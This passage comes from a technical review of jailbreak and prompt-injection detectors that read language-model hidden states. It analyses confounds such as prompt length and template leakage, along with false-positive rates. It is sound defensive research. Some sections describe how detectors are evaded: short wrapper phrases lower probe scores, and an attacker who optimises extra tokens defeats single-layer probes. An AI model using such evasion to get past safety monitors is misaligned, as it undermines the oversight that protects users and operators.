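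The training set contained 6,000 harmful requests and 6,000 benign ones from Dolly. For Mistral, which had weaker safety training, Qian and Sha also put 750 requests from each class into jailbreak templates. Few other detectors have this control. If a template appears in both classes, its presence alone does not reveal the label.

Qian and Sha also controlled for length in a pilot study of plain requests. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-3.5 write benign versions of similar length, with the two sets averaging 15.05 and 17.14 tokens. They then plotted the last token's hidden state along the two directions in which the prompts varied most. Harmful and benign requests formed separate groups in Llama-2, Vicuna and Mistral, but not in an uncensored 30-billion-parameter WizardLM model. All four models received the same text, so wording cannot fully explain the difference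 between them. But WizardLM also differs from the others in size, and a probe on the full vector might have separated the classes in WizardLM too.

Six jailbreak methods were then applied to 50 of the harmful requests. In Llama-2, the resulting jailbreak prompts lay closer to the plain harmful requests than to the benign ones. The harmful and benign classes no longer matched in length, because only the harmful class had jailbreak wrappers.

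### Peaks that depend on the classifier

In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) compared early, middle and final layers on actual jailbreak prompts. They used 240 prompts for GPT-J, an open 28-layer model, and 400 for Mamba-2, a 64-layer model that uses recurrence instead of attention.

Their method avoids pooling. For one layer, they stack the hidden states of all tokens in all prompts into a three-dimensional array X and approximate it as a sum of R simple terms:

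X(t, j, k) ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ(t) · bᵣ(j) · cᵣ(k)

Here t is the token position, j the component of the hidden state and k the prompt. Each term has a profile over positions, a profile over components and a weight for each prompt. An ordinary classifier uses the R weights of prompt k as features and learns to separate jailbreak from benign prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis tested four classifiers with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the prompts serves once as the test set. The table gives F1 in per cent for two of the classifiers at two layers per depth. Mamba-2's mixer is its counterpart to attention.

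| Vectors | Classifier | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, attention output | Random forest | 84.5, 80.4 | 90.0, 92.5 | 94.5, 90.1 |
| GPT-J, attention output | Logistic regression | 76.6, 77.1 | 77.1, 77.1 | 77.1, 76.2 |
| GPT-J, layer output | Random forest | 67.5, 70.0 | 69.6, 70.0 | 79.2, 90.4 |
| GPT-J, layer output | Logistic regression | 52.9, 53.7 | 75.8, 75.4 | 75.4, 91.7 |
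| Mamba-2, mixer output | Random forest | 78.5, 79.0 | 93.0, 93.5 | 80.2, 81.5 |
| Mamba-2, mixer output | Logistic regression | 76.0, 78.7 | 92.5, 93.0 | 77.7, 81.0 |

The best layer can depend on the classifier. On GPT-J's attention outputs, the random forest improves towards the final layers, while logistic regression stays at about 77% at every layer. On Mamba-2's mixer outputs, both classifiers score best in the middle layers. Some of the differences between layers are small. Nearly all the scores correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 240 or 400, which suggests that this version of F1 equals accuracy. If so, GPT-J's layer 16 (92.5%) and layer 26 (94.5%) differ by only five prompts.

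The prompts come from a public dataset for jailbreak classification. In the 2026 extension of the work, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis trace the dataset's jailbreak half to the long prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. They do not give the source of the benign half or the lengths of either half, and they report no length control. An F1 above 90% could therefore have many explanations, because the score that length alone can achieve depends on the benign half.

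The tensor method could pick up length especially easily. All prompts in the array need the same number of positions, so the experimenter has to pad short prompts or cut long ones. Suppose padded positions contain zeros and one term has a flat profile over 500 positions. The best-fitting weight of a prompt with T tokens is then proportional to T/500. A 40-token prompt gets 0.08 and a 400-token prompt gets 0.8, regardless of their content. Cutting all prompts to the length of the shortest would remove this effect.

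Cross-validation has two weaknesses here as well. Many jailbreaks in the collection are variants of one another, so random folds can put one version in the training set and a near-copy in the test set. The decomposition also uses all the prompts, including those later held out for testing. It does not use their labels, but a deployed detector would have to handle prompts that were not used to create its features.

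The 2026 extension uses 20 terms per layer and covers every layer of eight models, including base, chat and modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B and base and chat versions of Mistral-7B. F1 scores are high for all eight models, and the classes become separable in early layers. The base models never had safety training, and the modified Llama had lost its refusal behaviour, so the classifier can detect a difference that does not depend on refusal training. That difference may be the harmful content, which base models also represent, or the length and role-play format of the jailbreaks. Qian and Sha's length-matched requests did not separate in an uncensored model, which makes length and format more plausible, although the two studies used different methods.

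Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer with a high score does not necessarily cause the jailbreak to work, but they also test an intervention. In the modified Llama, they skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a normal answer. Skipping only the attention parts stopped 61 jailbreak prompts, and 92 benign prompts still got a normal answer. Most of the jailbreaks that got through were role-play prompts that repeat their instructions.

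The 78% is weak evidence that the chosen layers carry out the jailbreak. Garbled text counted as a successful defence, and skipping many layers can garble any answer. A classifier that detected only length would also have triggered layer skipping mainly on jailbreak prompts. The study lacks a useful comparison with skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers.

### Near-perfect scores from the first layer

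Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last token's hidden state at each layer and report accuracies of up to 99% in intermediate layers (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026). For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the AUROC is low at the embedding layer, jumps at layer 1 and stays high, and is close to 1 in the deeper layers.

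The harmful training class consists of 1,000 captions that software generated from sexually explicit images. The benign class consists of 1,000 sentences about the beauty of home life, each at most 20 words long, written by an OpenAI model told to convey warmth, comfort or happiness. Neither class contains jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues matched the structure of the two classes to reduce superficial differences in wording, but the topic, tone and source still differ. Vocabulary could easily explain the jump at layer 1, because one round of attention can bring an average of the earlier word vectors to the last token, which should be enough to tell sexual words from domestic ones.

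The final detector combines the hidden states of five to eight layers. The version for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 91.1% of the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. Liu and colleagues describe the benchmark as containing 5,000 jailbreak prompts and no benign ones, so this figure is recall, with no corresponding false-positive rate.

A test on 5,350 labelled texts from tweets, collections of harmful requests and synthetic sources better shows how often the detector raises false alarms. Its accuracy was about 84% for all six models compared. But the reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have been equally accurate, and the detector came close to doing that. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of 84.3%, precision of 84.9% and recall of 99.1% imply a false-positive rate of about 96%. The implied rates for the six models range from 91% to nearly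 100%.

Liu and colleagues also report recall at stricter thresholds on this dataset. The detector caught 5% to 26% of the harmful texts, depending on the model, at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 27% to 37% at a rate of 5%. By contrast, it produced no false positives at the normal threshold on three sets of prompts for image generators. That would make sense if the benign prompts there resembled the home scenes in the training data.

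In one experiment, Liu and colleagues tested wrappers by adding short phrases before or after the explicit captions, such as a statement that the content is fictional, and measuring how many captions each layer's probe still flagged. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, phrases before the caption mainly reduced detection in deep layers, while phrases after it mainly reduced detection in middle layers. No layer's probe was robust to every phrase. A layer chosen from results on unwrapped prompts can therefore miss a particular kind of jailbreak.

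Combining layers made the detector harder to evade. Liu and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the detector and let it optimise a string of extra tokens. Every attempt against a single-layer probe succeeded, after an average of 13.1 steps, while at most 58% of attempts against the combined detector did. An attempt counted as a success if the probe score fell below the threshold, which does not show that the model would have answered the altered prompt.

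### An early layer for unseen jailbreaks

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, trained a detector on plain requests without jailbreak wrappers and tested it on jailbreak prompts, a setting they call zero-shot. For every harmful request in the training set, they generated a benign one with a similar structure and a related topic. This limits what the detector can learn from length and subject matter during training.

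Lin and colleagues chose a layer without training probes. For each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, they averaged the hidden states over tokens and used a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence to estimate how much the distributions of benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts differed. The estimate compares how far each prompt is from its nearest neighbours in its own class and in another class. It peaked at the third and fourth layers, and they chose the fourth.

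Any property that differs between the classes can raise this divergence, including a wrapper that many jailbreak prompts share. Layer selection also used XSTest prompts and AutoDAN, an attack that evolves wrappers with a genetic algorithm. Both are also in the final tests, so the choice of layer was not entirely independent of the attacks used for testing.

A comparison on AdvBench shows how little the divergence peak says about detection. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three attacks on Llama 3:

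| Features | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 1 | 48.6 | 55.8 | 75.5 |
| Hidden states, layer 4 | 49.0 | 64.9 | 93.8 |
| Feed-forward features, layer 4 | 93.8 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| Feed-forward features, weighted by token | 97.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The detector that used hidden states from layer 4 had an F1 of zero on AutoDAN, so it caught none of the jailbreak prompts. Lin and colleagues report no AUROC for the hidden states, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of this failure. The large gain came from other vectors in the same layer. The feed-forward part of the layer computes two vectors, multiplies them component by component, and projects the product back to the size of the hidden state. Lin and colleagues train one classifier on each of the two vectors before the multiplication and average the outputs. They argue that the multiplication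 weakens the safety signal because the informative components of the two vectors rarely coincide.

The token weights replace simple averaging. A token gets less weight the further its vector lies from the average vectors of the plain training requests:

weight(t) = exp(−‖x(t) − v‖) / Σₛ exp(−‖x(s) − v‖)

Here x(t) is the token's feature vector, v is the average vector for either benign or harmful requests, and the detector averages the two resulting weights. Weighting tokens this way reduces the influence of unusual tokens in a wrapper, so the harmful request counts for more.

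Across three benchmarks and three attacks, the full detector averaged 96.3% accuracy on Llama 3, 94.4% on Mistral and 90.0% on Vicuna. False-positive rates can be calculated from the reported accuracy and F1. On XSTest with Llama 3, accuracy was 96.20% and F1 was 96.38% for all three attacks. These values fit a test set in which the detector flagged all 40 jailbreak prompts and 3 of 39 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 7.7%. On XSTest, the same calculation gives 1 of 39 for Mistral and 11 of 39 (28%) for Vicuna. On StrongREJECT, the detector for Llama 3 wrongly flagged 7 of 64 benign prompts (11%).

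These rates are high for production use, although the benign prompts were hard negatives. Only the harmful requests in the test set had wrappers, so the detector could have reached a 100% detection rate by detecting unfamiliar text rather than the harmful requests inside. Testing it on benign requests in the same wrappers would show which it was detecting.

### Entropy along the prompt

The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* tracks how steadily entropy rises or falls along a prompt and needs no trained classifier. Its positive class is mostly plain harmful requests.

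At each of eight evenly spaced layers, the method takes the hidden state of every token and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into a score for each word in the vocabulary. This shortcut is the logit lens. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities p(v), and their entropy is

H(t, l) = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens and low when a few dominate. Each layer gives one sequence of entropies, and the detector scores the trend of each sequence. One score, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction, estimated on separate data, is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. Another score, Kendall's τ, takes the number of pairs of positions in which entropy rises, subtracts the number in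 which it falls, and divides the difference by the total number of pairs.

The study highlights a depth of about 69%, which was the best position on average across the three models. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six pairs of harmful and benign datasets:

| Layer | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 0.604 |
| 8 | 0.936 | 0.622 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 0.600 |
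| 17 | 0.936 | 0.651 |
| 22 | 0.941 | 0.798 |
| 26 | 0.947 | 0.842 |
| 31 | 0.865 | 0.724 |

Layer 22 is at 69% of the model's depth, but monotonicity and Kendall's τ are both higher at layer 26. Monotonicity barely changes between layers 4 and 26, while τ rises in the later layers. In Qwen and Gemma, τ peaks at 56% and 54% of the depth, respectively. Since the models don't share a peak, 69% is a reasonable compromise for them. The researchers treat the depth analysis as exploratory.

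They conclude that trends in entropy matter more than overall levels. This holds for Llama at the highlighted layer but is less clear elsewhere. Mean entropy at the last layer has an AUROC of 0.912 in Llama and 0.919 in Qwen. In Gemma, maximum token entropy has an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.86 at every layer after the first, while monotonicity reaches at most 0.759. Prompt length could contribute to this result, as it does with maximum pooling.

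Length can also affect the trend scores. Suppose that entropy falls steadily over the first ten tokens of any text, as context accumulates, and then fluctuates randomly around a lower level. The expected τ would be about −0.90 for 15 entropy values but −0.19 for 100, because most pairs in the longer series lie in the flat part. The expected share of falling steps would drop from 86% to 55%. A short prompt would therefore look harmful in Llama and Qwen regardless of its content. AdvBench prompts are about as short as the 15-value example, so they would score as harmful compared with longer benign prompts.

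The study's hardest test fits this explanation. When the researchers used JailbreakBench's benign prompts as the safe class, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 in Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 in Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 in Gemma. They attribute the fall to the benign prompts' overlap with harmful ones in topic and wording. But overlap alone would lower the AUROC no further than 0.5. In Llama it was 0.420 against HarmBench and 0.090 against StrongREJECT, so the benign prompt scored as more harmful than the StrongREJECT prompt in 91% of pairs.

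A systematic reversal like this requires some property that favours the benign prompts. Brevity is a good candidate, since JailbreakBench's benign prompts are single short sentences. One of them, a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, has a τ of −0.667, so a short harmless question can produce a steep fall in entropy. The researchers name prompt length as an influence on entropy, but they did not control the trend scores for it, and they leave comparisons with length and vocabulary baselines to future work.

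### Where the best layer lies

The studies do not agree on the best depth, and they control for different things:

| Study | Prompts to detect | Best depth | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Sha | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks | Last layer, without a sweep | Length in the pilot; templates in both classes for Mistral |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Jailbreak prompts | Last two layers in GPT-J; middle in Mamba-2 | None reported for length or source |
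| Liu and colleagues | Explicit captions in training; several types in tests | High from layer 1 onwards | Sentence structure, but not topic or source |
| Lin and colleagues | Plain harmful requests in training; jailbreaks in tests | Layers 3 and 4 of 32, by divergence | Structure and topic of requests, but not wrappers |
| *What Intermediate Layers Know* | Plain harmful requests | 54% to 83%, depending on model and score | Equal class sizes; hard negatives in a separate test |

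Some of this disagreement comes from the methods, since a divergence, an entropy trend and a trained probe can peak at different layers of the same model. *SALLIE* avoids relying on one layer by averaging over layers, while Wang and colleagues checked the first, middle and last layers.

Even if every study found the same peak layer, the curve of probe scores across layers would not show whether the probes detect jailbreaks or prompt length. When length and the jailbreak label coincide perfectly, a probe for either gets the same score at every layer. A peak at layer 20 shows only that this type of probe separates the two sets of prompts best there. A larger training set with the same confound would not help distinguish the two properties.

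To get some of the missing information, the experimenter can train probes at the same layers to separate long from short benign prompts, or one harmless source from another, and compare the shape of the resulting curve with that of the jailbreak curve. In a small example of this comparison, the early- and middle-layer probes in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* ranked in opposite order on the two tasks. If the jailbreak curve rises at the same depth as the length curve, length remains a possible explanation. If the jailbreak curve rises much later, the probe probably also uses something else, but identifying it requires prompts in which harm, wrapper and length vary separately.

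## Nearest-neighbour detectors

A nearest-neighbour detector compares each prompt with stored examples instead of applying the same weights to every prompt, as a linear probe does. This could help if jailbreak prompts do not form a single group. *TERM* (2026) plots internal vectors from Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions and finds that families of jailbreaks lie in several separate regions and overlap with benign prompts. Such plots are weak evidence because they distort distances, but if the classes are scattered this way, a single direction would separate them poorly.

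### The algorithm

The store holds the hidden states of labelled prompts, with label 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. When a new prompt arrives, the detector compares its hidden state h with every stored vector z by cosine similarity:

cos(h, z) = (h · z) / (‖h‖ ‖z‖)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The detector takes the k most similar examples, and its score at layer l is the share of them that are malicious:

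p(l) = (1/k) × (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ)

Suppose k is 5, the detector uses three layers and the threshold is 0.5. If four of the prompt's five nearest neighbours are malicious at the first layer, three at the second and all five at the third, the average malicious share is 0.8, so the detector flags the prompt.

With k = 5, the score at one layer can take only six values, which makes it hard to set a threshold for a very low false-positive rate. Averaging over three layers raises the number of possible values to 16.

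### SALLIE

*SALLIE* applies this rule to last-token hidden states, for both text and images. Its malicious class combines jailbreaks with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document, web page or image to override the application's own. The researchers tested three small open models that accept images: Gemma-3-4B, Phi-3.5-vision and SmolVLM2-2.2B.

They averaged the scores over a band of neighbouring layers, and chose the band, k and the threshold on validation data. For text, the best band was the first half of the layers in Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 and the second half in SmolVLM2.

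The store holds about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. Its text portion has 30,000 benign prompts (20,000 from Alpaca), 10,000 injections and only 1,684 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection of long online prompts.

The test set's "text jailbreaks" are the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. The paper does not mention adding wrappers to them, so they are probably plain harmful requests. The table shows the results on new data:

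| Model | StrongREJECT prompts missed | Text injections missed | Benign texts flagged | F1, text | F1, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 20% | 25% | 6% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 0.2% | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The high miss rates on StrongREJECT may come from the contents of the store. A one-sentence harmful request looks more like an Alpaca instruction than like a 500-word role-play, so many of its neighbours could be benign.

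On text and images combined, the detector had an F1 of 0.87 with Phi-3.5 and 0.84 with Gemma-3. GPT-4.1-Mini, when asked directly whether each input was an attack, scored 0.93. It missed 7% of the StrongREJECT prompts and flagged almost no benign texts.

The false-positive rates also depend heavily on the validation data. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of benign validation prompts, but the Gemma-3 detector flagged 6% of the benign test texts. The benign validation texts were 14,042 exam questions and the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, so the exam questions largely determined the threshold. In the test set, the detector flagged 11% of the texts from Dolly, 7% of those from a reading-comprehension dataset and none of the hotel reviews.

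The PIShield baseline, a logistic probe on last-token hidden states, failed more severely and flagged every benign input in the test set. The researchers had fitted it to the same validation data and selected its best layer, which was layer 1. The probe had probably learned to separate exam questions from attacks by features such as format, which are already present at that layer.

### Distance from benign data

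Some detectors store only benign examples and flag any prompt that lies far from all of them. This approach is appealing because it needs no examples of attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such detectors flag prompts for being unfamiliar rather than malicious. A benign prompt of an unfamiliar kind is also far from the stored examples.

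They first show how a standard test hides the problem. They built two simple detectors from 414 benign inputs in one dataset, using the middle layer of LLaVA, a model for text and images. They tested the detectors on the rest of that dataset and on jailbreaks from three other collections. The AUROC was 0.964 for distance to the three nearest neighbours and 0.994 for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average relative to the data's spread in that direction. But all the benign test inputs came from the same dataset as the inputs used to build the detectors, so a detector that recognised only this dataset would have scored as well. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 0.977 when vectors from FLAVA, a separate model, replaced those from LLaVA.

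Representational Contrastive Scoring instead compares the distance to benign examples with the distance to malicious ones. Hua and colleagues choose a layer by using pairs of prompts with similar wording, such as a question about sniping the best deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. They then train a small neural network to project the last token's hidden state at that layer to 256 numbers. One version of the detector, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), computes

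score = dₖ(benign) − dₖ(malicious)

where dₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest example of a class and k is 50. The other version uses Mahalanobis distance. It fits a normal distribution to each dataset and subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious dataset from the distance to the nearest benign one. In both versions, a higher score means that the prompt is closer to the malicious data.

Suppose a benign question about tax law is at distance 0.9 from the benign examples and 1.4 from the malicious ones. A detector that flags anything more than 0.7 from the benign examples would raise a false alarm. The contrastive score is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, which correctly classifies the question as benign. But if the question were about equally far from both classes, a small difference in length or format could determine the sign of the score.

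The projection may make this worse, because its training objective pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart, in addition to separating the benign and malicious averages. Any property that identifies a dataset, including length and format, helps to group examples by dataset. A benign prompt formatted like those in a malicious dataset could therefore end up near them.

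Hua and colleagues report that both versions outperform earlier detectors on attack types absent from training. *SALLIE* reports less reliable results for KCD after retraining it on the paper's own data with three random seeds. With Phi-3.5, KCD had a mean F1 of 0.91, higher than that of *SALLIE*'s detector, but it flagged 32% of benign texts. With Gemma-3, its F1 on text was 0.94 and 0.95 for two seeds and 0.32 for the third.

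Those figures use thresholds chosen for a low false-positive rate. With the original threshold rule, KCD flagged about 90% of benign images on all three models. These images came from datasets outside the store, and the contrastive score is meant to prevent false positives on such inputs. The rerun used different models and data from the original study, and it came from the developers of a competing method. Still, it shows that including malicious examples in the store does not guarantee correct labels for unfamiliar benign inputs.

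### kNNGuard

A much smaller bank of examples can also work on some tasks. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) classifies prompts using 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples. It combines two nearest-neighbour scores, one from hidden states and one from sentence embeddings.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes how the detector works. The detector adds a system prompt before each input, instructing the model to classify that input, and takes the last token's hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers. It standardises each component using the mean and standard deviation of the bank of examples. The 13 nearest examples at each layer then vote, each with a weight of 1 divided by its cosine distance from the input.

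Layers that separate the two classes better get more weight. For each layer, the detector computes the Fisher ratio

J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (V₀ + V₁)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average unsafe and safe vectors, and V₁ and V₀ are the average squared distances of the examples from their own class average. The layer's weight is exp(J), divided by the sum of exp(J) over all nine layers. This favours the best layers only moderately. If the labels account for 30% of the variance at one layer and 10% at another, J is 0.86 and 0.22, and the first layer gets about 1.9 times the weight of the second. Length also raises J if it differs between the classes, so the weighting can favour layers where length is easy to read.

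The second score comes from MiniLM, a small model that turns a text into a single vector, called an embedding. The detector measures the confidence of each score by its distance from 0.5. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the detector uses only the score with the higher confidence. Otherwise it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. For example, a hidden-state score of 0.70 has a confidence of 0.20 and an embedding score of 0.10 has a confidence of 0.40, so the result is 0.10. If the embedding score is 0.25 instead, its confidence is 0.25, and the result is the weighted average, 0.45.

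*kNNGuard* (2026), by Mindgard, which developed the method with Lancaster University, claims an average F1 of 87.4% over six kinds of task. The false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 26.3% on average. In three of the tasks, the detector has to recognise whether a prompt is on topic, and the F1 scores are 99.1% and 99.3% for the two coding tasks and 95.3% for medical prompts. If 87.4% is a simple average, the other three tasks (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) average only about 77%.

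To find out what each part contributes, Ronchetti scored them separately on Aegis 2.0, a dataset of harmful and harmless content. This is a test of content moderation and not of jailbreak detection. The table gives AUROCs averaged over two models with about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4:

| Prompt length | Examples in the bank | Hidden states alone | Embeddings alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
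| 257–1,000 tokens | Short | 0.682 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | Short | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| 257–1,000 tokens | Long | 0.782 | 0.874 | 0.870 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | Long | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |

In all four cases, the embeddings alone did better than the embeddings and hidden states combined. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, the combination had an AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.742 for the hidden states alone.

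Ronchetti also used the detector to check whether an answer agreed with a passage. With embeddings, it performed close to chance at every input length, while with hidden states it had an AUROC above 0.99 on short inputs. Hidden states seem more useful when the label depends on how parts of the text relate to each other. Harmful content is often recognisable from its topic, which may explain why the embeddings did so well on Aegis.

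### When every long example is a jailbreak

A nearest-neighbour detector can do well in a test because of prompt length and then fail on long benign prompts. Suppose each hidden state has two components, the first for harm and the second for length. All the stored benign prompts are short, at (−1, −1), and all the stored jailbreaks are long, at (1, 1). A user pastes in a long contract and asks for a summary, which gives the vector (−1, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.32 to the jailbreaks and −0.32 to the benign prompts, so all its nearest neighbours are jailbreaks and it gets the highest possible jailbreak score. A very short harmful request at (1, −2) would have only benign neighbours and get a score of zero.

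A test set with the same imbalance would reveal neither error, and the detector would get a perfect score.

Storing long benign prompts corrects this error. One at (−1, 1) would have a similarity of 0.95 to the contract. The store needs several of them, because with k = 5 a single long benign neighbour lowers the score only from 1.0 to 0.8, and it takes three to bring the score below 0.5. Storing short harmful requests would correct the opposite error.

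Ronchetti tested a related case where the bank has only short examples of both classes. On Aegis, the AUROC for Qwen's hidden states fell from 0.777 on short prompts to 0.587 on prompts over 1,000 tokens, and for Gemma's it fell from 0.706 to 0.521. Ronchetti then added a second bank, with 50 long examples of each class, and used it for all prompts over 256 tokens. This raised the two models' average AUROC on the longest prompts from 0.554 to 0.722. Each prompt is compared only with examples in the same broad length range, so length has less influence on which neighbours it gets.

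A single bank with 25 short and 25 long examples per class reached 0.672 on the longest prompts. It also lowered the combined score's AUROC on short prompts, from 0.810 to 0.791 in Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 in Gemma. Ronchetti attributes this to the standardisation, which uses one mean and one standard deviation for two groups of vectors that differ by length.

The other detectors have weaker controls for length. The store in *SALLIE* includes 10,000 benign texts from the same collection as its injections. Some of these benign texts may be long, but the paper does not report prompt lengths or describe any matching. Hua and colleagues use closely matched pairs to choose a layer, but this does not balance the lengths of the examples used for detection.

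### Near-copies in the store and the test set

If versions of one jailbreak template end up in both the detector's stored examples and the test set, the detector can score well just by recognising the template. The random folds that Kadali and Papalexakis used allow this overlap.

This leakage can affect any probe, but a nearest-neighbour detector is especially exposed because it searches for the most similar example. Distance weighting increases the effect. Suppose a jailbreak has one near-copy in the store, at a cosine distance of 0.01, and 12 benign neighbours at a distance of 0.5. With inverse-distance weighting, the near-copy has a weight of 100 and the others have 2 each, so the near-copy gets 81% of the vote. In an unweighted vote it would get 8%.

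Random splits make such leakage almost certain. For example, combining 20 harmful requests with each of 10 templates gives 200 jailbreak prompts. If a random 80% of them go into the store, each test prompt will typically share its template with about 15 stored prompts and its harmful request with about seven.

Splitting by template solves the first problem by putting all versions of a template on the same side. To separate the requests too, the experimenter could reserve two templates and four requests for testing. This leaves 8 × 16 = 128 prompts for the store and 2 × 4 = 8 for the test. The experimenter must discard the other 64, which combine a reserved template with a stored request or a stored template with a reserved request. Eight prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate, so a strict split requires many more templates.

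Ronchetti removed any Aegis test prompt that was identical to a bank prompt or had the same first 200 characters. This filter catches templates that begin with a long fixed text, but not those that start with the harmful request or change a word near the beginning. For the test of answers against passages, Ronchetti excluded every example that shared a passage or question with the bank. Both methods are forms of grouped splitting, though the data were not jailbreaks.

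*SALLIE* separates some of its data by source. Its store contains no StrongREJECT prompts and no examples of the layout used in one set of injections, which the researchers rendered as images. But the text injections in the store and the test set come from the same collection. The researchers state that the samples do not overlap but do not say whether they share templates, and they leave a test that holds out one source at a time to future work. Hua and colleagues hold out whole types of attack, which is stricter than holding out templates if the harmful requests are also new.

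### Nearest neighbours and linear probes

Nearest-neighbour detectors have no weights to fit, so they can start with few examples, such as kNNGuard's 100. But they can detect a type of jailbreak only if it resembles one of the stored examples. A linear probe can apply its learned direction to prompts unlike any in its training data. This helps if the direction represents harm, but if it represents length, the probe can misclassify new prompts because of how long they are.

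Updating is also simple, because the operator can add or delete examples without retraining. Mindgard claims that building a 100-example bank took 7.95 seconds, compared with nearly seven hours for fine-tuning a language model on 13,854 prompts. The advantage over a linear probe is much smaller. Both need one pass through the model for each new example, and fitting a logistic probe to a few thousand stored vectors usually takes seconds. Enlarging the bank may also require a new threshold.

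Nearest-neighbour detectors need far more memory than linear probes. The image detector for Gemma-3 in *SALLIE* stores 2,560 numbers per example at each of 17 layers, which takes 10.4 GB in total. Linear probes for the same layers would need about 43,500 numbers in total, or less than 0.2 MB. Each search took about one second per image. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, was used to reduce each vector to 64 numbers. This cut the memory to about 0.3 GB and the search time to under 50 milliseconds, with almost the same accuracy.

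A nearest-neighbour detector gives large components of the hidden states more influence, whether or not they help identify jailbreaks. If one of 2,560 components equals 100 for every prompt and the rest vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated prompts have a cosine similarity of about 0.80. By contrast, a linear probe can offset a constant component with its bias term.

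Standardising the components, as kNNGuard does, removes the constant but ties the detector to the prompts in its bank. In Ronchetti's passage task with Qwen, the average benign vector for new short inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the bank's average benign vector, compared with 0.26 for inputs over 1,000 tokens. Some of the longer inputs came from other datasets, so length may not explain the whole shift.

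## Comparison with classifiers that see only the text

A language model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they cannot contain information about the prompt that the text lacks, but they can make that information easier to use. For example, the hidden states may already encode that killing a Python process refers to software, so a probe only has to read the result. To show that hidden states help in this way, a probe has to outperform the best classifier that has no access to them, using the same training and test prompts. Some probes fail this test. Wang and colleagues found that simple word-count classifiers matched theirs, and in Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard, embeddings from a small separate model worked better than hidden states for recognising harmful content.

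### A ladder of baselines

Text-only classifiers range from a single number to a complete language model:

| Baseline | What it receives | What it can pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Number of tokens or characters | Long wrappers, short instructions |
| Surface counts | Numbers of line breaks, digits, capitals and question marks | Format and templates |
| Word or character n-grams | Weighted counts of short sequences | Vocabulary, stock phrases, topic |
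| Sentence embedding | One vector per prompt from a separate model | Meaning, including paraphrases |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | The whole prompt | All of these, plus word order and context |

A probe that outperforms only the length baseline may still depend on vocabulary. Even if it outperforms a classifier based on word counts, it may do no better than one that uses a good text embedding.

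An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words or characters. Researchers usually weight n-gram counts by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives rare terms more influence. In its simplest form, the weight of a word in a prompt is

weight = (times the word occurs in the prompt) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training prompts and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the training set consists of "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Five words, including "kill", occur in both prompts and get a weight of ln(2/2) = 0. "Python" and "process" each get ln(2/1) ≈ 0.69 in the first prompt, and "person" gets the same in the second. Common software adds 1 to the logarithm, so that shared words keep some weight.

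A logistic regression on these numbers learns one coefficient per word. It could learn only from this small training set that "person" suggests harm and that "Python" and "process" do not. It would wrongly flag a question about killing a person in a video game, and it would have no basis for classifying a question about killing a neighbour. Character n-grams help a little with new words, because "kill", "killing" and "killer" share several character sequences.

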